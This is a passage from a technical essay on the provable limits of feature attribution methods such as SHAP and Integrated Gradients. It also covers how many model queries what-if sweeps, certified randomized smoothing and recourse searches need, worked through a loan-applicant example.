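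The score can also have the wrong sign for half of all inputs when the model is a curve. Take $f(t) = t^2$ with values evenly spread between −1 and 1. The average output is ⅓, so the score is $x^2 - ⅓$, which is positive only if $x$ is more than about 0.58 away from 0. But raising the feature slightly increases the output for every $x$ above 0 and decreases it for every $x$ below 0. The sign is therefore wrong for $x$ between 0 and 0.58 and between −1 and −0.58.

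According to Proposition 3.10 in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a simple family of polynomial models. The proof requires a baseline with a mean of zero, although the proposition doesn't list this condition. Centring the features before training satisfies it.

For a linear model, dividing the score by the applicant's value minus the average corrects the sign. In the original loan example, the applicant's two SHAP scores for income become −0.10/−10 and 0.06/6, which both equal the true slope of 0.01. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering a linear model's coefficients as one of the known guarantees for SHAP.

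But someone with a black box doesn't know whether it is linear. At $x = 0.5$ in the $t^2$ example, the corrected score is about −0.17, but the true slope is 1. For an applicant who is exactly average, the correction divides zero by zero.

### Results on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks that were not built to mislead. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and asked the direction and sensitivity questions for 20 examples. They turned each score into an answer by comparing it with a cut-off. A lower cut-off detects more real effects but also produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every cut-off, the share of real effects detected against the share of non-effects wrongly reported as effects. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and SHAP and Integrated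 Gradients often did no better.

These curves show average performance over examples, while the theorem is about the worst model. The curves are better evidence than the theorem of what a bank would experience with its own network.

But the experiment does not show that sweeps are reliable, because the correct answers came from the sweep itself, so it could not be wrong. A fair test would have compared both the 20-query sweep and the SHAP scores with an independent standard, such as a sweep of 10,000 queries or, for small networks, the largest change computed exactly.

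The rule for reading the scores also put SHAP at a disadvantage. The test used the sign of the raw score as the direction of the effect, which is wrong for a linear model whenever a person's value is below average. Some of SHAP's errors could therefore come from that rule, though the ROC curves don't show how many. Dividing each score by the person's value minus the average might have avoided them.

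The sensitivity results also depend on the choice of relative cut-off, the 80th percentile of the variance, which took 100 further sweeps to set.

*DECAF* (You, 2026) came closer to an independent comparison, although for a different question. It added two yes/no features, a candidate factor and a context, to a dataset of forest cover types with 54 features. The factor affected the output in one context, and switching to the other context was meant to preserve, remove or reverse that effect. But *DECAF* used each classifier's predictions on held-out data to determine what it had actually learned. The 135 trained classifiers included linear, tree-based and neural models.

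The table gives the rank correlation between each method's result and the model's actual behaviour:

| What the model did | SHAP | Average size of the output difference | DECAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved the effect | 0.781 | 0.657 | 0.864 |
| Reversed the effect | −0.205 | −0.001 | 0.987 |

The middle column compares the model's outputs for pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, which is the simplest kind of what-if query. SHAP was better than this comparison at identifying preserved effects, but neither was useful for identifying reversals. The output comparison's failure is unsurprising because it averages absolute differences, which discards their signs. Running the same pair in both contexts and keeping the signs would show a reversal directly. DECAF tracks the signed difference as it gradually reveals the two inputs to the model. The results that favour it come from its own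 developer.

### Comparing the costs

On tabular data in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, SHAP used about 50,000 model evaluations per example (100 × 500), while a sweep used 20 per feature. The bank could sweep both income and debt with 40 evaluations, and sweeping a 100-feature model would take 2,000 in total. Sweeping every feature would take as many evaluations as SHAP only if the model had 2,500 features.

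This comparison favours the sweep in a few ways. An analyst can run SHAP with far fewer samples and accept noisier scores. The percentile cut-off also adds 100 sweeps, or 2,000 queries, although an applicant who already knows her $\varepsilon$ doesn't need it. And because the sweep changes one feature at a time, it can't reveal combined effects, such as when the bank approves a loan only if income rises and debt falls. SHAP does evaluate combinations, though it then averages them.

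For images, the advantage can disappear. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so 20 queries per pixel would take about a million queries. Methods for explaining image classifiers need far fewer queries, as You's count shows for ImageNet-9, a set of photographs with altered backgrounds.

| Method | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 1 | 1 |
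| Integrated Gradients along a path of blurred images | 12 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 | 16 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 16 | 16 |
| DECAF | 18 | 0 |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 49 | 0 |
| RISE (covering random parts) | 256 | 0 |

A forward pass is one run of the model, the same as a query. A backward pass computes derivatives and needs access to the model's internals, so only the last three methods work on a black box.

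Few people ask what-if questions about single pixels, though. To test whether the background affects the classification, an analyst can query the model twice, once with the original photograph and once with a different background. Occlusion is itself a set of what-if queries, and 49 of them are enough to test every patch in a seven-by-seven grid. The number of queries an image model needs therefore depends mostly on how many separate changes the analyst wants to test, which can be very many if she has no idea where to look.

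### Recourse that jumps

Methods other than SHAP and Integrated Gradients also have provable limits. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove one for every method that gives one score per feature, whether or not the method is complete.

A method is recourse sensitive if its scores always point towards a change that the person can make and that would get her what she wants. Only the direction of the scores matters, not their size, and if several directions would work, any of them will do. If nothing would work, the scores can be anything. A method is robust if its scores change continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice. It can be proved that, for any reasonable way of measuring what the person wants from the output, there is a continuous model for which no method can have both properties.

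One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out enough from the background. It measures this by the squared difference between the person's average brightness and the background's. Let $d$ be the person's average brightness minus the background's, on a scale where the site requires $d^2 \ge 1$, and suppose a user can change $d$ by at most 1.5.

At $d = 0.9$, the user has to make the person lighter relative to the background, because the dark solution at −1 is 1.9 away. At $d = -0.9$, she has to make the person darker. A recourse-sensitive score is therefore positive at 0.9 and negative at −0.9. If the score is continuous in $d$, it must be 0 somewhere in between. The site rejects every picture in that range, and every user there could fix hers, but a user whose score is 0 can't learn from it which way to change her picture.

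The model in this example is a square function, and Fokkema and colleagues show that the conflict can occur even with quadratic functions. They also construct cases in which LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad give a direction that doesn't help. At least one such case must exist for SmoothGrad, because other researchers had already proved that its scores are continuous.

The conflict remains if querying produces a single recommendation. Fokkema and colleagues include counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with the desired outcome. At $d = 0.01$ the nearest acceptable picture shows a lighter person, and at $d = -0.01$ a darker one. A program that finds the nearest acceptable picture by querying will make the same jump.

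A sweep can avoid the jump by showing the user the whole curve. Two users at 0.01 and −0.01 would see almost the same curve, with acceptable pictures at both ends. Fokkema and colleagues suggest something similar in discussing methods that return several sets of scores at once. If a system can show only one recommendation, it is better to give up robustness, since a user whose picture the site has rejected gains little from advice that resembles her neighbour's but doesn't work.

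### Defences of attribution

A defender of SHAP could object that the impossibility theorem is about the worst case. A single bizarre function can bring the detection rate down to 0, even if no training process would produce it. SHAP may still work well on the bank's network.

This is a fair objection to the bends in the proof, but the opening example used the simple models $t$ and $-t$, which have no bends. The two debt models that gave a score of −0.024 don't need to be strange either. Both can stay between 0 and 1 and never change faster than 0.04 per thousand dollars, the limit the bank used for its sweep. With that limit, a sweep can tell them apart, but their SHAP scores are still the same.

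Günther and colleagues studied which assumptions about a model would make an explanation informative. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what someone already knows about it, and keep those that match its output for one input. Then they keep only the functions that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less complex set of functions. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels.

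By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is informative about shallow ones. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but they are if both the gradients and the curvature are low. One example is a nearly linear function with tiny, steep wiggles, where the gradient at a point describes the wiggle there and reveals nothing about the overall slope.

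These results support using attribution for simple models, but people most want explanations of more complex ones. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make explanations informative by disclosing how simple or robust a model is, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region. They doubt that explanations without such additions could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

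Querying also requires assumptions. According to Günther and colleagues, counterfactual explanations are informative about functions with a limited Lipschitz constant but not about all differentiable functions, and a sweep's guarantee depends on the same kind of limit. Once a bank knows the limit, though, it can make the sweep's answer as precise as it likes by adding queries. Calculating a SHAP score more precisely only gives a better estimate of the same number.

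Training rules out many of the models in the theorem, but it still leaves a lot of freedom. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 evaluation of attribution methods for electrocardiogram classifiers, compared networks trained on the same data and task from different random starting points. All of them performed well, yet the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. It was only 0.57 for recognising a normal sinus rhythm, a simple task in which few parts of the trace should matter.

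Each map may still have described its own network correctly, because the networks may have learned different patterns. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences when features are strongly correlated, since nearly equally good models can then rank the same features in opposite orders. It calls this result "not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes Shapley values for each model". For a loan applicant, this means that advice from either attribution scores or a sweep may not apply after the bank retrains its model.

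The defence that SHAP was never meant to predict changes is the most convincing of these. SHAP is meant to divide an output among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the three axioms behind Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result. The first is local accuracy, their version of completeness. The second gives a score of 0 to any feature that has its baseline value. Under the third, if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are already known, its score in the first model must be at least as large too. Once someone has decided how to treat unknown features, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all three axioms.

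None of these axioms concerns what happens if the applicant gets a raise. Anyone who accepts the defence must therefore also accept that the bank needs another method to answer her what-if questions.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues more broadly that many attribution methods have no formal problem to solve other than the one the algorithm itself defines. This criticism applies to this defence because the axioms, though sensible checks, don't establish that the scores are correct for any particular use. They also leave the bank to choose the comparison group, and that choice reversed the signs of both of the applicant's scores.

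### Repairing the scores

Some researchers have tried to make SHAP depend less on distant inputs. *VARSHAP* (2025) cites the impossibility result as a formal statement of this problem and proposes a local method based on variance. This brings the score closer to what a sweep measures. But variance doesn't show whether the output rises or falls, and it doesn't determine the largest change, as the two earlier sweeps with equal variance showed.

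Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found a question that can be answered with SHAP. Data scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP scores over many people and drop the feature if the average is small. The paper first shows that this can go wrong, using a counterexample where the data lie on a ring and one feature has a SHAP score of 0 at every point even though the output depends on it.

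This is possible because SHAP combines feature values from different people. Some of the combinations lie off the ring, where no real data exist, and the model's outputs there can cancel the effect the feature has on the ring. The same could happen at a bank where every applicant with a high income also had high debt, because SHAP would still query the model about people with high incomes and no debt.

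The solution is to compute the scores for those artificial combinations as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP score is 0 for every combination of values that the features take separately, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. They also prove that if the feature's average score is small, dropping the feature has only a small effect. In practice, an analyst shuffles each column of the data separately before running KernelSHAP, the usual sampling program for SHAP. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true scores badly.

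This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it uses scores from many inputs. With one feature, the score is $f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$. If it is 0 at every $x$, the output always equals its average, so $f$ must be constant. The score at a single input can miss an effect. For example, if $X$ has mean 0, the score for $f(t) = t$ is 0 at $t = 0$ but 1 at $t = 1$.

A bank could use this method to show that a feature such as an applicant's postcode has almost no influence on its model and is safe to remove. An applicant couldn't use it to decide what to do about a feature that does matter. It would also take 50 million queries at the sampling rate in the experiments above, with 50,000 evaluations for each of 1,000 shuffled applicants.

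## How many queries a guarantee needs

A sweep can't find an effect that appears only when two features change together, so the bank has to query combinations to look for one. Twenty values of income and 20 of debt make 400 combinations. If the loan form had ten entries and the bank tried 20 values of each, there would be about ten trillion combinations.

A guarantee needs far fewer queries than that, but the number depends on the question. To be sure of finding an effect that occurs only in one small region, the bank may need tens of thousands of queries with 10 features and billions with 20. To find out which of two groups of inputs has the higher average score, or whether effects are common, it needs a few hundred or a few thousand queries, however many features the model has.

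### Random queries in a box

Suppose $p$ features can move, each within a range of width $\delta$ from its lowest value to its highest. The possible inputs form a box, which is a rectangle if only income and debt can move. The Lipschitz constant $L$ now limits how much the output can change when several features move at once, each by at most one unit.

The simplest test picks $n$ inputs at random from the box, queries the model on each, and reports an effect if any output differs from $f(x)$. If the model's output is constant throughout the box, the test never raises a false alarm, so its correct-clearance rate is 1. Theorems 5.1 and D.1 of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* put the detection rate at

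$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

The formula comes from the case where the output differs from $f(x)$ by $\varepsilon$ at just one input, the peak. Because the output changes at a rate of at most $L$, it must still differ from $f(x)$ at every input whose features are all within $\varepsilon/L$ of the peak. Those inputs form a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$, and a query anywhere inside it reveals the effect. The cube spans a fraction $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of the box's width in each feature, so it fills a fraction $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$ of the box's volume, which is the chance that one random query lands in it. The rest of the formula converts this into the chance that at least one of $n$ queries does.

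Bilodeau and colleagues give a ten-pixel example with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The cube spans 0.4 of the box in each pixel, so a random query hits it with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about once in 9,500 tries. They say roughly 20,000 queries give a detection rate of over 90%. The formula gives 87.7% at 20,000 and reaches 90% at about 21,960, so their figure is slightly too low.

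### Peaks in the corner of the box

The formula has a bigger problem with peaks near the edge of the box. In the final version of the preprint, which Bilodeau and colleagues updated for publication in PNAS, the proof of Theorem D.1 uses the volume of the whole cube around the peak. That is correct only if the whole cube lies inside the box. If the peak is at the edge of one pixel's range, half of the cube is outside the box, where no queries are made, so the chance of a hit is halved. The figures below are calculated from the paper's assumptions, but the paper doesn't state them.

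At a corner of the box, every pixel is at the edge of its range, so the chance is halved ten times. It falls to

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p} = 0.2^{10},$$

or about one in 9.8 million. In that case 20,000 random queries would find the peak only 0.2% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it would take about 22.5 million. Because the detection rate is a worst case, it has to allow for a model with a lone peak in a corner.

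An evenly spaced grid avoids the problem. Dividing each pixel's range into three equal cells and using their midpoints gives $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations. Each cell is 0.0167 wide, so every input in the box is within 0.0084 of some grid input in every pixel. A peak of 0.01 can't fall to zero over that distance, so at least one output on the grid must differ from $f(x)$, even if the peak is in a corner.

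The table shows how the numbers grow if $L$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ stay the same.

| Features that can move | Midpoint grid, certain detection | Random queries, 90% detection, peak well inside the box | Random queries, 90% detection, peak at a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | 57 |
| 5 | 243 | 224 | 7,195 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 21,960 | about 22.5 million |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 210 million | about 220 trillion |

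Random querying takes fewer queries than the grid in part of the third column, but an analyst who doesn't know where the peak is can't rely on that.

The number of queries also depends heavily on $L$. If $L$ were 3 instead of 1, the ten-pixel grid would need eight values per pixel, or more than a billion queries. If $L$ were still 1 but the analyst wanted to ignore differences of less than 0.005, because rounding errors might cause them, the grid would need five values per pixel, or almost ten million queries.

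Finding an effect at a corner takes millions of queries only when the model is flat nearly everywhere. In the toy loan model, the highest score in any box is at the corner where income is highest and debt is lowest. But the score also differs from the applicant's at almost every other input in the box, so the first random query would reveal an effect.

### Hidden bumps

Theorem D.2 in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses an argument about hidden bumps to give a lower bound on the number of queries any method needs. This limits how much a cleverer choice of queries could improve on a grid.

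Start with a model whose output is constant throughout the box. Now imagine adding a single bump to it, with a height of $\varepsilon$ and sides as steep as $L$ allows, so that the output is back to normal at a distance of $\varepsilon/L$. Fill the box with $N$ places where such a bump could be, none of them overlapping. One query can check only one place. As long as every query misses the bump, the outputs are the same as for the flat model, so choosing later queries on the basis of earlier outputs gains nothing. If the bump is equally likely to be in any of the places, $n$ queries find it with a probability of at most $n/N$. When they miss it, the test has to treat the model as it treats the flat one. Hence

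$$\text{detection rate} + \text{correct-clearance rate} \le 1 + \frac{n}{N}.$$

Without queries, the limit is 1, the same as for a coin. Each query raises it by only $1/N$.

In the ten-pixel example, a bump is 0.02 wide and the box is 0.05 wide, so two bumps fit side by side in each pixel. That gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ places for a bump, so a test that never raises a false alarm needs at least 922 queries to detect 90% of effects. This minimum is far below the grid's 59,049 queries.

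Most of the gap comes from the edge of the box again. Only a bump's peak has to be inside the box, and the rest can extend outside it. Peaks at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, measured from the lower end of each pixel's range, give three places per pixel, and the bumps still don't overlap. That makes 59,049 places in total, so any method needs about 53,000 queries for 90% detection. With 20,000 queries, no method can guarantee a detection rate above about 34%, so choosing the queries more carefully can't make the claim of over 90% true.

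The figure of 53,000 is also achievable by querying 90% of the grid's inputs, picked at random. Every peak has at least one grid input close enough to reveal it, and that input has a 90% chance of being picked.

Research on optimisation gives the same count for the related task of finding an input whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, proves that this requires either as many queries as the smallest number of regions of radius $\varepsilon/L$ that cover all the inputs, or one fewer. Covering the ten-pixel box takes 59,049 cubes. Benning remarks that the best algorithm is therefore "a dumb type of grid search".

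Queries that also return the gradient don't remove the problem. The model is flat away from the bump, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show where the bump is. Assuming that the model is smooth helps somewhat. If the slope, and not just the output, can change only at a limited rate, a bump of the same height must be wider. Benning shows that the number of queries then grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{p/2}$ instead of $(1/\varepsilon)^{p}$. For ten features, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the queries by 32 instead of 1,024, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of features.

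### Searching adaptively

These results are about models whose outputs provide no useful information until a query happens to land in the right place. Benning points out that the grid is optimal only because the outputs provide no useful information in the worst case, and that an algorithm should use such information when it exists. A trained loan model usually has some slope that shows where scores are higher.

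*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* similarly shows that, with $p$ features, the worst-case gap between the true maximum and the highest output found after $n$ queries shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/p}$. With ten features, halving the gap therefore takes 1,024 times as many queries. But the proof that no method can beat this rate uses functions that are almost constant except for a spike, which the paper describes as having little practical interest.

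Its own algorithm, LIPO, uses $L$ to limit the possible outputs in the same way as the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, but it draws inputs at random and skips any that can't match the best output already found. For any number of queries, it is at least as likely as purely random search to reach a given output. If the function has a single highest point and falls away from it in proportion to the distance, the gap between the best output found and the true maximum shrinks almost exponentially with the number of queries.

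However, the guarantee contains the term $2(2\sqrt{p})^{p}$, which is about 205 million for ten features. The exponential rate gives a useful limit only when the number of queries is much larger than this. In *LIPO+*, Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove that algorithms of this family quickly resemble purely random search as the number of features grows. They also checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

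Suppose $L$ is 1 and a query returns an output 0.01 below the best so far. Then no input within 0.01 of the queried input in every pixel can beat the best. With one pixel, this eliminates up to 40% of the range. In the ten-pixel box, it eliminates at most about one ten-thousandth of the volume, so the algorithm still has to search nearly all of it.

Reducing the number of features that move independently usually helps more. If an analyst only wants to know what happens when all ten pixels get brighter or darker by the same amount, the ten pixels act as one feature and three queries are enough. Those queries don't cover the case where some pixels get brighter while others get darker, so this approach makes sense only if that case doesn't matter.

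Knowing the model's structure can help even more. If the model is monotone in every entry on the form, two queries are enough to find the highest and lowest scores in the box, whether ten features can move or a thousand. The highest score is at the corner where every entry has its most favourable value, and the lowest is at the opposite corner.

### Comparing averages

The direction question compares two averages, and random queries can estimate an average well without covering the box. For example, the bank may want to know whether a higher income raises the score on average while the other nine entries on the form also vary. It draws inputs at random, half with incomes above the applicant's and half below, and compares the mean scores.

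Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent random values is likely to be from its true value, and it uses nothing about the values except their range. For two groups of $n$ queries each, with scores between 0 and 1 and true averages that differ by $\gamma$, it gives

$$\Pr(\text{the means come out in the wrong order}) \le e^{-n\gamma^2}.$$

If the gap $\gamma$ is 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 5% when $n$ is about 1,200, so the bank needs about 1,200 queries on each side for 95% confidence.

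Neither $p$ nor $L$ appears in this formula, so the same 1,200 queries per side are enough for a form with a hundred entries or a decision tree whose score jumps. A narrow peak that would take millions of queries to find doesn't matter, because it is too small to change an average by much.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of queries, so a gap of 0.01 takes about 30,000 queries per side. A narrower range of scores reduces the number. If the bank knows that every score in the box is between 0.32 and 0.52, the range is a fifth as wide, and a gap of 0.05 takes only 48 queries per side.

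Evenly spaced queries are a better choice than random ones when only one feature varies. In the sweep of the applicant's debt, the mean scores for lower and higher debts differed by 0.0085, and ten evenly spaced queries on each side were enough to show that the lower debts had the higher mean. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,660 random queries per side for 95% confidence about a gap of that size, even if the bank uses the narrower range of scores. Even spacing becomes impractical only when many features vary at once.

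If the true gap can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of queries gives a guarantee. Suppose we add either a tiny bump or a tiny dip to a flat model, somewhere among the higher incomes. The bump gives higher incomes a better average than lower incomes, and the dip gives them a worse one. Queries that miss the altered region return the same outputs for both models, and the region can be arbitrarily small, so the two worst-case rates can't add up to much more than 1. Knowing $L$ doesn't help, because the height of the bump or the depth of the dip can shrink along with the region.

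The original direction question has this problem because it asks only which average is larger. It needs either a smallest gap that counts, like the $\varepsilon$ in the sensitivity question, or a third possible answer. With 1,200 queries per side, the bank can name a direction if the observed means differ by more than 0.05 and otherwise say that they are too close to tell apart.

### How common effects are

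A bank may care more about whether an effect is common than whether it exists anywhere. For example, clerks sometimes mistype an applicant's figures, and the bank may want to know whether such small errors often change its decision. It can draw errors at random, query the model on the altered forms, and count how often the decision changes.

Suppose at least 1% of such errors would change the decision. The chance that $n$ random queries all miss them is then at most $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 299. So if 299 queries in a row leave the decision unchanged, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of errors change it. More generally, when $n$ out of $n$ queries show no effect, the upper limit on the share with an effect is

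$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$. Like the comparison of averages, this works for any number of features and any model.

The bank should fix the number of queries in advance. If it will accept one changed decision, it needs 473 queries to reach the same conclusion. It can't plan for 299, see one change, and then continue to 473, because that gives the model two chances to pass and raises the error rate above 5%.

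The result also depends on how the bank draws the errors. If it draws them uniformly but clerks mostly leave out a digit, the 1% limit doesn't apply to the errors they actually make.

In the ten-pixel example, the cube around a hidden peak takes up only about 0.01% of the box, so 299 queries could all show no effect even if the peak exists. Missing it may be fine for a bank checking typing errors, because such a rare error would rarely do harm. For a loan applicant, a share below 1% can still be enough, because she needs only one combination of changes that works and can choose it deliberately. Someone trying to trick the model can do the same.

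### Certifying an averaged model

Another way to avoid the hidden bump is to change the model so that it can't have one. Randomized smoothing builds a new model, the smoothed classifier, which runs the original on many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common decision. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) credits the standard version, which uses Gaussian noise, to a 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues, and notes that the method works with any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier on noisy inputs.

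The noise limits how fast the vote can change. If two applicants' figures differ by much less than the noise, their noisy copies have nearly the same distribution, so the underlying model can't give the two groups very different votes. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every feature, the share of votes for a decision can't change by more than about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore gives the vote share a known Lipschitz constant, even if the original model's constant is unknown or, as with a decision tree, doesn't exist.

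If at least a share $q$ of the noisy copies get the same decision, and $q$ is more than one half, the smoothed classifier makes that decision for every input within a distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Distance is Euclidean, which means it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the features.

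With more than two classes, there are two ways to compute the radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares them. The formula above treats all the other classes as one, so it gives nothing if the leading class has less than half of the votes. The alternative compares the leading class with the runner-up. As *Position* (2025) sets it out, the radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right),$$

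where $q_1$ is a lower confidence limit for the leader's share and $q_2$ an upper limit for the runner-up's. With limits of 45% and 30%, the first formula certifies nothing, while the second certifies a radius of about $0.2\sigma$.

Nobody can compute the true shares exactly, so they have to be estimated by querying. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that programs use to recognise altered copies of an image, describes the usual procedure:

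1. Query the model on $N_0$ noisy copies of the input and note which decision is the most common.
2. Query it on $N$ new noisy copies and count how many get that decision.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the decision's true share from this count, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is based on exact binomial probabilities.
4. Put the limit into the formula for the radius, or decline to certify the input if the limit is too low.

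The second set of copies has to be new. If the first set were reused, a decision that came first partly by luck would have an inflated count, and the limit would be too high.

When all $N$ copies agree, the lower limit at 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/N}$. This is the calculation that gave 299 queries for a 1% share. The radii below are the largest that each number of queries can certify:

| Noisy copies, all with the same decision | Lower limit on the share | Certified radius |
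|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.05% | $1.89\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | $2.75\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | $3.43\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 99.997% | $4.01\sigma$ |

A hundred queries certify almost half the radius that 100,000 do. When some copies disagree, extra queries add even less. If 900 out of 1,000 copies agree, the radius is about $1.19\sigma$, and unlimited queries with the same 90% share would raise it only to $1.28\sigma$.

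### What smoothing costs

Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of $1,000 to the applicant's income and debt, and all 1,000 noisy copies are refused. The smoothed classifier will refuse her after any change within $2,750, such as earning $1,900 more and owing $1,900 less.

But the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original model. Noisy copies would almost never land exactly on the possible spike at a debt of $14,250, where the original network's score briefly reaches 0.500, so the certificate would be the same whether or not the spike existed. If the spike exists and the bank uses the original network for its decisions, the applicant could get the loan by paying off $1,750, even though the certificate is correct. If the bank uses the smoothed classifier instead, the certificate describes the decisions she will actually get, but the bank has to make many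 queries for every loan decision, not just for every certificate.

The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, but with more features, the guarantee covers a smaller change to each one if they all change equally. Gaussian noise typically moves a picture of 224 by 224 pixels a distance of about $224\sigma$. If the classifier gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the certificate covers changes of up to $2.75\sigma$, or about $0.012\sigma$ per pixel when spread evenly over the picture. To certify a visible change to the whole picture, an analyst would have to add so much noise that the classifier might no longer recognise anything.

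The trade is better with ten pixels. The corners of the box in the earlier example are about 0.079 from its centre, so 1,000 agreeing copies, with noise of standard deviation 0.029, would certify the whole box. The grid needed 59,049 queries. The noisy copies require fewer because the guarantee covers their majority vote instead of every individual output.

If each certificate has 95% confidence, up to 50 out of 1,000 could be wrong on average. To be 95% sure that all 1,000 are right, the bank can divide the 5% risk equally among them. With 1,000 agreeing copies per applicant, this reduces the radius from $2.75\sigma$ to $2.33\sigma$, a fairly small loss.

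Recent work on smoothing has mostly tried to reduce the number of queries. *RRISE* (2026) describes sampling for each input as the main obstacle in applications that need fast answers. Some methods use fewer copies for easy inputs and more for ambiguous ones, while others reuse results from closely related classifiers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites findings that relatively few samples can yield useful certificates, which fits the slow growth of the radius in the table.

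*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* saves queries by weakening the guarantee. Where it can, it uses a substitute for the certificate that needs fewer queries, and it uses the full certificate elsewhere. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits how often certificates are wrong across a population of inputs, not the risk for each input separately. This could be enough for a bank that wants to report how stable its decisions are across all applicants. It is weaker evidence for a single applicant, because the errors could be concentrated among people like her.

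## Finding changes that reverse a decision

The loan applicant's third question was which changes would get her loan approved. To answer it, she needs one altered form that the bank would approve and that she could one day truthfully submit, not a guarantee about every input in a box. She also needs to know if no such form exists, because otherwise she may spend years paying off debt and still be refused.

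The bank can list every version of the form she could attain and query the model on each one, or it can start from her present form and try larger and larger changes until the decision flips. Checking a complete list can prove that no change she could make would help, but the list quickly becomes too long to check.

### What a person can change

A model will accept an input in which the applicant is ten years younger. To keep such inputs out, the bank needs actionability constraints, which are rules about how the entries on the form can change. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give six kinds for lending:

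| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Immutability | Nobody can choose to change their age |
| Monotonicity | A record of a recent payment can appear but not disappear |
| Integrality | The number of late payments is a whole number, at most 12 |
| Valid encoding | Exactly one of "owns", "rents" and "other" is true |
| Logical implication | Without a savings account, the savings balance is zero |
| Causal implication | A longer account history makes the person older |

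The last three tie features together, so a change to one can force changes to others. Cheon and colleagues write the new input as

$$x' = x + v + z(v),$$

where $v$ is the change the person makes to one feature and $z(v)$ is everything that follows from it. If the applicant waits two years to build up her account history, $v$ adds two years to the history and $z(v)$ adds two years to her age. A plain sweep of account history would hold her age fixed and query the model about someone who doesn't exist.

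### Responsiveness scores

The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of attainable changes to it that produce the desired decision:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = \text{approved}].$$

Here $R_j(x)$ is the part of the reachable set that the person can get to by changing only feature $j$ and whatever changes as a result. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model approves the input and 0 otherwise.

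Cheon and colleagues illustrate this with a 24-year-old whom the model rejects. She has three loans and no guarantor. She can pay off loans or find a guarantor, but she can't change her age.

| Loans | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (now) | no | refused |
| 2 | no | approved |
| 1 | no | refused |
| 0 | no | approved |
| 3 | yes | approved |

Two of the three possible changes to her loans reverse the decision, so loans score 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor entry also reverses it, so that entry scores 1. Age scores 0 because it has no possible changes to test. Scoring all three features takes four queries.

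The table is more useful to her than the scores because it shows that paying off one loan is enough and that paying off two would get her refused again, which nobody could guess from "2/3". Cheon and colleagues defend ranking features by score because lenders' notices name features without saying how much to change them, and a person who has to guess the amount does best with a feature for which most amounts work. That is a good argument for such notices, but a bank that has made the queries already knows which amounts work and could print them.

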